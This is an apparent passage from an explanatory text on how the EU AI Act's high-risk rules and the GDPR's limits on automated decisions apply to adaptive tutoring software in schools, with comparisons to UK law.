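The software's supplier sets its intended purpose, but a school can change it. Under Article 25 of the Act, a school that repurposes an ordinary practice tool for a high-risk use can take on the supplier's legal duties. A mathematics department could unknowingly do this by starting to base grades on a progress dashboard. If the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it wouldn't have to give the school the technical documents it would then need.

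The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a tutor that ends practice after three right answers in a row, even if it covered a fitted Bayesian model that made the same decision.

### The exception that profiling removes

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use appears in Annex III. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. The draft's examples include a program that averages a student's existing grades and one that flags a teacher's unusual grading for human review.

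The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person. The European Commission's examples of profiling include predicting someone's ability to perform a task, which closely describes knowledge tracing. A supplier whose student model feeds into grades could hardly avoid the high-risk rules by calling the estimate "preparatory".

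Profiling removes the exception only for systems whose use Annex III already covers, so it doesn't make every tutor high-risk. Under the draft, a tutor that estimates Ana's knowledge only to choose her next hint would still fall outside the high-risk category.

### What the high-risk rules require

The Act requires the supplier's training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A model fitted in one American school district would need checking before a Portuguese supplier used it to inform grades.

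Suppliers must check for bias that could lead to discrimination, which sometimes requires sensitive data such as ethnicity or disability. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, allows them to process such data when other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The amendment also gives this permission, under similar conditions, to schools and suppliers of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to check for bias. Gender and eligibility for free meals are not among the law's special categories of data, so the audits of Eedi data described earlier would not have needed this permission.

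A high-risk system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The Act doesn't specify which metrics a tutor should use. A supplier could report only an AUC, so schools buying the software should ask for a reliability curve as well. If a system keeps learning from its own use, the supplier must guard against biased outputs shaping its future data. This is a risk for any tutor that decides which items learners see.

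The software must let the people who oversee it understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They should also be aware that people tend to trust automated advice too much. Schools must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, and must tell learners when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Reviewing only the predictions the software withholds would be weak oversight, because most of the errors in the Eedi test were among the predictions it did not withhold.

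### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendment postponed most high-risk duties for education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. This deadline probably covers much of the software sold to state schools.

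Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, covering how suppliers manage quality. The Commission's classification guidelines will not be binding even once final. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word on what the Act means.

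Two rules already apply. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law has banned emotion recognition in educational institutions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, so tutoring software can't use a webcam to infer that a student is bored or frustrated. Suppliers and schools must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, but the amended duty doesn't require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

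### Data protection and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers tutoring software that keeps records on identifiable learners, whether or not the software is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing Ana a place in an advanced class might well count as such a decision, but choosing her next equation is too minor.

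The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions have exceptions for decisions based on explicit consent, a contract or a specific law, usually with a right to human review. The regulation's preamble says such decisions should not concern children, so the exceptions are a poor basis for school software.

A decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a teacher signs it. European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier whose mastery estimate largely determines which class a school puts a learner in.

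Learners can also ask for a copy of their data and have inaccurate data corrected. But in a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam, the same court held that the right to correction doesn't let candidates change their wrong answers after the exam. Ana could demand a correction if the software marked her wrong for 5x = 20 when she had entered something else. If she mistyped, the record is accurate, and whether she gets another try depends on how the tutor is designed.

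Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances, with tighter limits for sensitive data. They must tell the person affected, let her respond to and challenge the decision, and provide human intervention if she asks. These rules apply unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, so a British school that wanted to avoid them would still have to show that its teachers did more than approve the software's recommendation.
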